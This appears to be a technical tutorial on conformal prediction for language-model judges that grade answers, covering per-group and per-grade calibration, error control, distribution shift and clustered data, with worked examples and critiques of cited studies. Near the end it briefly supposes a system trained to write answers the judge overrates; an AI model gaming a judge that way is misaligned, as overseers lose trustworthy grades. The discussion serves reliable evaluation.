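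The solution is to choose a few groups beforehand and calibrate separately in each. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter's canvases of separate rectangles. If the school knows the group before grading, as it does with the task, it runs the usual four steps once per group, and the usual proof holds within each. Vovk motivates the method with a predictor that errs for 10% of men and no women, so both groups could object to a stated error rate of 5%. The method also allows a different α for each group.

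### Fourteen tasks in three groups

Kumar and colleagues ran R2CCP on each of the 14 tasks separately and sorted the tasks by interval width, using a trial split of the data.

| Group | Tasks, with LLaVA-Critic's average width |
|---|---|
| Easy | AesBench 2.08, MM-Vet 2.18, WIT 2.38, COCO 2.43 |
| Medium | Mind2Web 2.69, Conceptual Captions 2.70, TextVQA 2.81, LLaVA-Bench 2.92, VisitBench 2.96, ChartQA 3.08 |
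| Hard | ScienceQA 3.27, MathVista 3.37, DiffusionDB 3.41, InfographicsVQA 3.50 |

The intervals span 52% of the scale on AesBench, which concerns the look of images, and 88% on InfographicsVQA, which asks questions about infographics. The abstract's figures of about 40% and 70% come from dividing the interval widths by 5, but the scale from 1 to 5 is only 4 wide. The other two judges ranked the tasks similarly to LLaVA-Critic, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.82.

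The paper does not report coverage for each task. Each task had only 129 to 395 calibration answers, and fitting the network on those same answers lowers coverage most when there are few of them, so some of these widths may come from intervals with less than 90% coverage.

A wide interval also needn't mean that the judge is bad at the task. LLaVA-Critic's grades correlated best with the human ones on ChartQA, at 0.51, but the interval width there was 3.08, compared with 2.38 on WIT, where the correlation was only 0.16. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge can rank answers well without grading them reliably, and recommend comparing answers in pairs on such tasks. The spread of the human grades probably matters too. If answers about charts tend to be plainly right or plainly wrong, their grades will lie far apart, which makes the answers easier to rank but their grades harder to cover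 with a short interval.

The next table compares a single threshold with one for each of the three groups, using rounded intervals.

| Group | Coverage, one threshold | Width | Coverage, threshold per group | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0% | 3.55 | 97.5% | 2.96 |
| Medium | 99.1% | 3.60 | 98.7% | 3.49 |
| Hard | 96.7% | 3.63 | 98.2% | 3.78 |
| All | 98.1% | 3.60 | 98.2% | 3.47 |

With one threshold, the intervals for easy tasks were almost as wide as those for hard tasks. Separate thresholds narrowed the intervals for easy tasks by 16.6% and widened those for hard tasks by 4.1%. Because rounding lifts coverage so far above 90%, these figures don't show whether coverage on the hard tasks was below 90% before rounding. Calibrating directly on sets of whole grades would avoid this excess coverage.

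### A benchmark with short intervals

On a second benchmark, Polaris, the same judge and method gave intervals 4.5 times narrower, with a width of 0.68 and 89.9% coverage. Polaris contains 8,726 image captions. Several people graded each caption, and the researchers converted the average grade to a whole number. LLaVA-Critic matched this grade on 80.9% of the captions.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the short intervals to a well-defined task and cleaner human grades. The two benchmarks also differ in how hard their items are. LLaVA-Critic correctly graded 99.6% of the captions with a human grade of 1, but at most 64.2% of those with any other grade. Its overall accuracy was 80.9%, so at least 47% of the captions must have a human grade of 1. Many of the short intervals could therefore come from obviously wrong captions.

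The choice of judge also matters. Phi-4 had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human grades on a sample of 924 captions, and its intervals averaged 3.60 in width.

### Six answers with a grade of 1

On the main benchmark, coverage varied much more by human grade than by group of tasks. These are the figures for LLaVA-Critic with R2CCP, before rounding:

| Human grade | Test answers | Coverage | Average width |
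|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 53.0% | 3.14 |
| 2 | 360 | 86.9% | 3.18 |
| 3 | 637 | 99.7% | 3.09 |
| 4 | 880 | 98.2% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 648 | 92.4% | 2.92 |

The intervals missed the correct grade for almost half of the worst answers, which are the ones a user most wants to catch. LLaVA-Critic scored these answers 1.7 grades too high on average, and its intervals were hardly wider than for other answers. Grouping the tasks can't fix this, because bad answers occur in every task.

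Calibrating by grade can guarantee coverage for each grade. The human grade of a new answer is unknown, so the school tests each candidate grade against its own threshold. For example, the set includes grade 2 if that grade's score is at most the threshold from calibration answers that humans graded 2. If the new answer's human grade is 2, the answer is interchangeable with those calibration answers and the coverage proof applies.

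Suppose a school has 200 graded answers and wants 90% coverage for each grade.

| Grade | Calibration answers | Score used as threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation of true coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | None | 100% | 0 points |
| 2 | 14 | 14th | 93.3% | 6.2 points |
| 3 | 40 | 37th | 90.2% | 4.6 points |
| 4 | 85 | 78th | 90.7% | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 55 | 51st | 91.1% | 3.8 points |

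The threshold for grade 1 is the 7th smallest score, but there are only six, so the threshold is infinite and every set includes grade 1. An excellent answer that would have got {4, 5} now gets {1, 4, 5}. Filling the gap with grades 2 and 3 gives a set of all five grades.

Three more answers with a grade of 1 would give a finite threshold, but that threshold would be the worst of only nine scores. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that even with ten answers, true coverage for that class has a 10.7% chance of falling below 80%. At the school's rate of 3%, collecting fifty such answers would mean grading about 1,670 answers. The school can instead add old answers that teachers graded 1, since calibrating by grade doesn't require the grades to occur at their natural rates. The added answers must be a fair sample of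 those graded 1 on the same kind of task, not the ones that were easy for the judge to identify.

### Sharing data between grades

Ding and colleagues designed a compromise for problems with hundreds of classes. They use part of the calibration data to compute several quantiles of each class's nonconformity scores, then group classes with similar quantiles into clusters. They use the rest of the data to set a threshold for each cluster. Classes with too few examples go into a "null" cluster, which uses a single threshold calculated from all classes together.

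On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they measured the average distance between each class's coverage and 90%. These results use the one-minus-probability score:

| Threshold | Gap, 10 examples per class | Set size | Gap, 50 examples per class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 5.2 points | 1.9 | 5.3 points | 1.9 |
| One per class | 7.7 points | 354.4 | 3.4 points | 5.1 |
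| One per cluster | 4.9 points | 2.5 | 3.1 points | 2.6 |

The clusters matched or beat separate thresholds with far smaller prediction sets. But with five grades and only six answers graded 1, the method would put grade 1 in the null cluster, which uses the overall threshold, and that threshold gives grade 1 too little coverage.

The school could merge grades 1 and 2 by hand, which gives twenty answers and a usable threshold. The guarantee then applies to the two grades together. If 30% of the merged group are 1s, the sets could cover every 2 but only two thirds of the 1s and still reach 90%. Ding and colleagues prove that if the score distributions of classes in a cluster never differ by more than ε, coverage in each class is at least 1 − α − ε.

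*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proposed a weaker target that needs less data: macro-coverage, the plain average of the coverage rates for each class. For the five grades in LLaVA-Critic's table, it is 86.0%. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) show how to guarantee it in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*. Each grade gets a fifth of the total weight, divided equally among its calibration answers, so each of the six answers graded 1 has a weight of 1/30. The method subtracts the largest weight from α, which leaves 0.1 − 0.033 = 0.067. The threshold is the smallest score for which the answers scoring above it have a total weight of at most 0.067.

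Six answers are enough for a finite threshold here. But macro-coverage can still be 90% when coverage is 50% for grade 1 and 100% for the other four grades.

### Adaptive scores

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, changed the score and kept a single threshold. They attribute uneven coverage to applying the same minimum probability to easy and hard cases. In the earlier example, a minimum of 0.3 covered 95% of the easy answers but only 70% of the hard ones, whose true probabilities were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. APS instead adds grades, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a target. With a target of 0.825, the hard answers get three grades and 90% coverage, and the average set grows from 1.5 grades to 2.

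If the model's probabilities are right, every answer gets at least the target coverage. In Ding and colleagues' ImageNet tests, APS with a single threshold cut the average coverage gap between classes from 5.2 points to 2.6, but the average set grew from 1.9 labels to 25.9.

When a judge is certain but wrong, the probability of its first grade alone takes the total past almost any target, so APS can't separate the easy answers from the hard ones. Even perfect probabilities wouldn't ensure coverage of a rare grade. Suppose 5% of the answers that look like a 4 get a 1 from the human, and nothing in the text or image distinguishes them from the rest. The set {4} is right for 95% of these answers but misses every 1.

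## Multiple-choice questions: small sets and a change of subject

A school would most like to accept sets with a single grade, such as {4}, without asking a teacher. One of the earliest tests of that idea with a large language model used exam questions instead of graded answers. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues applied split conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B, which newer models have long surpassed. They used questions from 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark with four options per question. The options have no order, but the method is the same as in the essay study, with the letters A to D as label tokens and one minus the label's probability as the score.

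Because the model's answers depended on the sample question in the prompt, Kumar and colleagues wrote ten prompts per subject, each with a different sample question, and averaged the ten sets of label probabilities. They split each subject's questions in half at random 100 times. The smallest calibration sets had only about 50 questions.

| Subject | Average set size, 90% target | Average set size, 80% target |
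|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Business ethics | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Coverage met the target in all 16 subjects, but at 90% coverage the average set held 3.3 of the four options. In the hardest subjects, a program that ignored the question could do as well. If it left out one random option on 40% of questions and returned all four on the rest, it would cover 90% of the answers with an average of 3.6 options. For 80% coverage, it would need an average of 3.2 options. The sets for college chemistry and formal logic were no smaller than that.

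The small sets were more useful. In most subjects, sets with one option contained the right answer close to 90% of the time, well above the model's accuracy over all questions, and accuracy fell as the sets grew. Kumar and colleagues propose using set size to filter out poor answers. They describe coverage as consistent across set sizes, but it can't be consistent everywhere, because a set of all four options always contains the right answer. In formal logic, an average size of 3.7 means that at least about 70% of the sets had all four options. If overall coverage was 90%, the remaining sets contained the right answer at most about two thirds of the time.

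### How wrong single-grade sets can be

In the earlier essay example, 90% overall coverage went with single grades that were right only 85% of the time. The gap can be much wider when many sets are full, because the smaller sets then account for all the misses. Suppose a school checks its sets on 1,000 answers:

| Set size | Answers | Sets that contain the teacher's grade | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
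| 1 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 2 or 3 | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| 5 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The school has exactly the coverage it asked for, but four in ten of the single grades are wrong. In general, if a share s of the sets contain one grade, the accuracy of those sets can be as low as 1 − α/s. With α = 0.1, that is 50% if a fifth of the sets contain one grade, and 0% if a tenth do. The near-90% accuracy in the MMLU study is therefore specific to LLaMA-13B and those subjects.

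### Controlling errors among accepted grades

A school can control the error rate among the accepted grades directly. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, did this for judges that compare two responses and pick the better one. Their procedure accepts a judgment when the judge's confidence reaches a cut-off, and it chooses the cut-off in four steps:

1. List the possible cut-offs in advance, from the strictest to the loosest.
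2. At each cut-off, count the accepted calibration judgments and the wrong ones among them.
3. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were α. The cut-off passes if this chance is below a limit δ.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed.

Here is how it might run on a school's grades with α and δ both at 0.1:

| Cut-off | Accepted | Wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 10% | Result |
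|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.4% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 2.4% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 140 | 11 | 25% | Fail |

The school uses 0.90. At 0.85 the observed error rate is 7.9%, but a judge with a true error rate of 10% would have an observed rate that low a quarter of the time.

Testing several cut-offs on the same answers usually requires a correction, since a bad one may pass by luck, but the fixed order makes the correction unnecessary here. The procedure can only end at a bad cut-off if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which has probability at most δ. The school can then say that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, no more than 10% of the accepted grades will be wrong. Even with no errors, a cut-off needs at least 22 accepted answers to pass.

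Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries, using 500 calibration pairs and a target of 90% agreement with people. A small model judged each pair first, and pairs it judged with low confidence went to a larger one. Over 1,000 random splits, the procedure accepted 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits. Choosing a cut-off for GPT-4 by its raw calibration error, without step 3, accepted 57.7% but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The label probabilities were overconfident, so they measured confidence by prompting each judge five times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the results.

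*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a looser rule. Every accepted calibration judgment adds −α to a total if it is right and 1 − α if it is wrong, and the total must be −1 or less. At α = 0.1, this means (errors + 1)/accepted ≤ 0.1, where the added 1 counts the new judgment as an error, as in the ordinary conformal threshold. The rule allows 13 errors among 140 accepted answers and would choose the 0.85 cut-off in the table. It aims to control the error rate on average over calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee than that of Jung and colleagues.

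Even that guarantee can't hold for every judge, contrary to the paper's theorem. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Any judgments the rule accepts will be wrong 12% of the time on average, so the rule can meet a 10% target only by accepting none. But in 28% of calibration sets (0.88¹⁰), the ten most confident judgments are all right by chance. That satisfies the rule, so the school would accept judgments with a 12% error rate.

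The flaw had little visible effect in the experiments, which used 1,000 calibration pairs and a confidence measure that picked out errors. The error rate among accepted judgments was between 9.7% and 9.9% for four judges on three benchmarks. The share of judgments accepted ranged from 24.6%, for the weakest judge on the hardest benchmark, to 98.3%.

Badshah and colleagues leave the grading of single responses to future work, but both methods need only each judgment to be marked right or wrong. Grades are harder because judges match the human grade less often than they pick the better of two responses. A judge that is right a third of the time, as LLaVA-Critic was on answers about images, may have no cut-off that passes. The school could count a grade as wrong only when it is two or more steps from the teacher's.

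### Asking again with fewer options

Larger sets can go back to the model instead of to a person. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) started from questions with 15 options and removed wrong options at random. The accuracy of three language models rose almost steadily as the list got shorter. Since nobody knows beforehand which options are wrong, their method keeps only those in a conformal prediction set. If the set for a four-option question is {C, D}, the model gets the question again with only those two, relabelled A and B. If the set is empty, has one option or includes all of them, the method keeps the model's first answer.

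Vishwakarma and colleagues describe a trade-off, because the set sometimes drops the right answer. When the score is the model's own label probabilities, dropping it never makes a correct first answer wrong. A set that isn't empty always includes the most probable option, so if the right answer is missing, the first answer was already wrong. The risk is that the model changes a right answer to a wrong one on the second try. Suppose 500 questions have sets of two or three options, the right answer is in 470 of the sets, and the first answer was right on 250. The second answer then has to be right on more than 250 of those 470 questions, about 53%, to improve accuracy.

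They report higher accuracy on MMLU and two other datasets, with larger gains when they trained a new score to make the sets smaller. Grading would probably not benefit as much, because a wrong option in a quiz is only a distraction, while the grades 1 and 5 in a rubric help define a 3. When Sheng and colleagues showed a judge its own interval, the judge mostly kept its first grade.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

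These guarantees assume that the calibration items and new items are exchangeable. To test what happens when they aren't, Kumar and colleagues calibrated on each subject and measured coverage on the other 15. With a threshold calibrated on high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was about 83%. Between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, coverage stayed closer to 90%.

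The 83% coverage is weak evidence on its own. With about a hundred questions in each subject, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points even without any shift, so roughly one pair of subjects in twenty would come out that low by chance. There are 240 pairs of different subjects to pick an example from.

Newer models haven't removed the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, tested eight models on MMLU-Pro and found larger errors when the calibration questions came from a different discipline. They also found error rates above the target within a single discipline, which they attribute to outlying questions. But random halves of one pool are exchangeable even with outliers, so a correct procedure can't exceed its target error rate on average. A likelier cause is that earlier methods dropped calibration questions when no sampled answer was correct, a step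 that *SConU* criticizes. *SConU* instead declines a new question if the model is more uncertain about it than about nearly all the calibration questions, which filters out hard questions but doesn't help to answer them.

The largest failures come from the study by Sheng and colleagues, who calibrated on SummEval's news summaries and tested on DialSumm's 1,400 graded dialogue summaries, then did the reverse. Both datasets use the same four criteria and three raters per summary. The table gives coverage for GPT-4o mini, with coverage after rounding to valid grades in brackets.

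| Criterion | Calibrated on SummEval, tested on DialSumm | Calibrated on DialSumm, tested on SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 79.1% (86.5%) | 53.7% (92.1%) |
| Consistency | 18.5% (31.3%) | 66.5% (80.5%) |
| Coherence | 86.1% (89.6%) | 56.5% (63.3%) |
| Relevance | 84.8% (91.6%) | 82.8% (90.9%) |

Across all three judges, only one of the 24 results reached 90% coverage before rounding, and six did afterwards. Coverage fell to 18.5% because the intervals calibrated on SummEval were only 0.54 wide. News summaries rarely contradict the article, so their consistency grades are close together. The same judge needed intervals about 1.8 wide on DialSumm when calibrated on that data. When calibrated on DialSumm and tested on SummEval, the intervals were 1.84 wide and still missed a third of the grades, so they must often have been in the wrong part of the scale. Sheng and colleagues found that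 coverage tended to hold up better when the calibration grades were spread fairly evenly.

### Weighting the calibration answers

If only the mix of items changes, weights can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration item by how much more common its kind is among the new items than in the calibration set.

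Suppose 80 of a school's 100 calibration answers are on an easy topic and 20 on a hard one, but the new answers are split evenly between the two topics. Each easy answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, for a total of 100. The threshold is the lowest score at which the answers scoring above it, plus the new answer, have at most 10% of the total weight. For a new hard answer, the total is 102.5 and the limit is 10.25. Subtracting the new answer's 2.5 leaves 7.75, which is enough for three hard answers to score above the threshold.

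The unweighted method would leave nine answers above its threshold. If all nine are hard, the sets miss about 45% of the hard answers and 22.5% of the new mix. With three hard answers above the threshold, the sets miss about 15% of the hard answers and 7.5% of the mix.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of a deliberately shifted test set, and weighted ones covered 90.8%. Weighted coverage varied more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted items determine the threshold. A common formula for the equivalent number of unweighted items is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the school's 100 answers, it gives 64.

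The weights here were known exactly. A school would have to estimate them, but for that it needs only new answers, not grades for them. Two further conditions are harder to meet:

- The new items must resemble some of the calibration items, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states in its version of the theorem. No weight can make up for a topic that the calibration set lacks. A rare topic is nearly as bad, since a new answer that holds more than 10% of the weight by itself gets all five grades. 
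- The same answer must get the same human grade, on average, before and after the shift. In the swap between SummEval and DialSumm, the raters, the source texts and probably the meaning of a given label probability all changed, so weights wouldn't have repaired it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also treat the case where the frequency of each grade changes but answers with a given grade look the same as before. The weights then depend on the grade, and the school has to know how common each grade is among the ungraded answers.

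### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the damage without assuming anything about the kind of shift. The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration item in advance, for example lower weights for older items. Coverage then falls below 1 − α by at most

(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

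Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole dataset and its distribution after item i and the new item trade places. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the items are independent and item i's distribution is at distance t from the new item's, dᵢ is at most 2t − t².

Suppose a school has 100 graded answers from last year and 100 from this year, and last year's answers are at a distance of 0.2 from this year's. For last year's answers, dᵢ is at most 0.36. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 36/201, or 17.9 percentage points. Cutting the weight of the old answers to 0.1 lowers the bound to 3.6/111, or 3.2 points. If last year's answers are in fact no different, the weights don't reduce coverage, but they do reduce stability somewhat.

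In practice, nobody would know that the distance is 0.2, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying coverage. The bound also holds when the distances are measured between nonconformity scores instead of whole essays. These distances are often much smaller, since two years' essays can differ in ways that don't affect how well the judge grades them.

### Adjusting as the grades come in

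Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the attempt to describe the shift and correct the error rate as they go. After each item, the rate for the next one is

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set missed the human grade and 0 if not. With α = 0.1 and their step size γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Larger steps follow a shift faster but make the sets swing more. On stock-market data, a fixed rate failed badly for one company during the 2008 crisis, while the adjusted one stayed close to 90%.

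The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. The working rate can't drift far below 0, because below 0 the sets contain every grade and can't miss. For a similar reason, it can't rise far above 1. So the share of misses over T items differs from α by at most 0.905/(0.005 × T), or 181/T. This bound is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 essays and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee covers only the average, so a run of full sets could make up for a run of empty ones.

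The method needs the human grade soon after it produces each prediction set, but a school whose teachers grade everything has little use for the sets. The school could instead have teachers grade a random sample and update only on those grades. The sharper results in the 2021 paper assume that the model and the comparison scores never change. The follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), calls this a clear problem because one should recalibrate on the most recent data when the distribution shifts.

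### What changes when a language model does the grading

Some breaks in exchangeability are peculiar to language-model judges, and they are not equally expensive to fix.

| Change | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Different label probabilities for the same answer | Run the new judge on the old calibration answers and reset the threshold |
| Changed prompt | The same | The same, unless the rubric changed too |
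| New systems write the answers | Answers unlike the calibration answers | Have people grade a sample from the new systems |
| Items share a source | Less information than the number of items suggests | Split by source |

The human grades remain valid after a new model version or a reworded prompt, so recalibrating takes only some computing time. Sheng and colleagues found that five wordings of their prompt gave nearly the same interval widths, with coverage between 88% and 91%. But they built new intervals for each wording, so the result doesn't show that a threshold calibrated with one prompt remains valid for another.

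New systems are a harder case. If a developer trains a system to earn high grades from the judge, the system may learn to write answers that the judge overrates. The same label probabilities then correspond to lower human grades, and neither weights nor a new threshold computed from old answers will reveal this change.

### Sixteen summaries of one article

Sheng and colleagues split SummEval's summaries at random, so nearly all of its 100 articles have summaries in both the calibration and test halves. The measured coverage therefore applies to new summaries of articles already in the calibration set, but most users will want to grade summaries of new articles.

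In the extreme case, all 16 summaries of an article have the same nonconformity score, perhaps because the judge misreads the article. A random split puts about eight of them in each half, so the two halves have nearly the same scores and measured coverage is close to 90% every time. But the threshold rests on only 100 different scores, so its true coverage on new articles has a standard deviation of 3 points and could be 85% even if every split looks fine.

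With few articles, coverage falls short even on average. For example, five articles give 80 summaries. The threshold is the 73rd smallest of the 80 scores, which belongs to the worst article. A new article is worse than all five with probability 1/6, so coverage is 83.3%.

The split must therefore keep all summaries of an article on the same side, as the spinal study did with patients. This makes the test honest, but the threshold also needs a correction. The ordinary rule counts the new item as a miss, and here the whole new article has to count, as 16 misses. With 50 calibration articles, m missed summaries are acceptable if

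(m + 16) / (51 × 16) ≤ 0.1,

which allows 65. The threshold is the 735th smallest of the 800 scores instead of the 721st. The usual proof then applies to articles in place of summaries, provided that the articles are exchangeable, and it guarantees 90% coverage for a summary picked at random from a new article. With five articles the condition can't be met, so every set contains all the grades. As with single answers, the minimum is nine.

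The 16 systems raise the same problem, since each has summaries in both halves. To learn how well the sets would work on a system missing from the calibration set, a user also has to hold out every summary by some of the systems.
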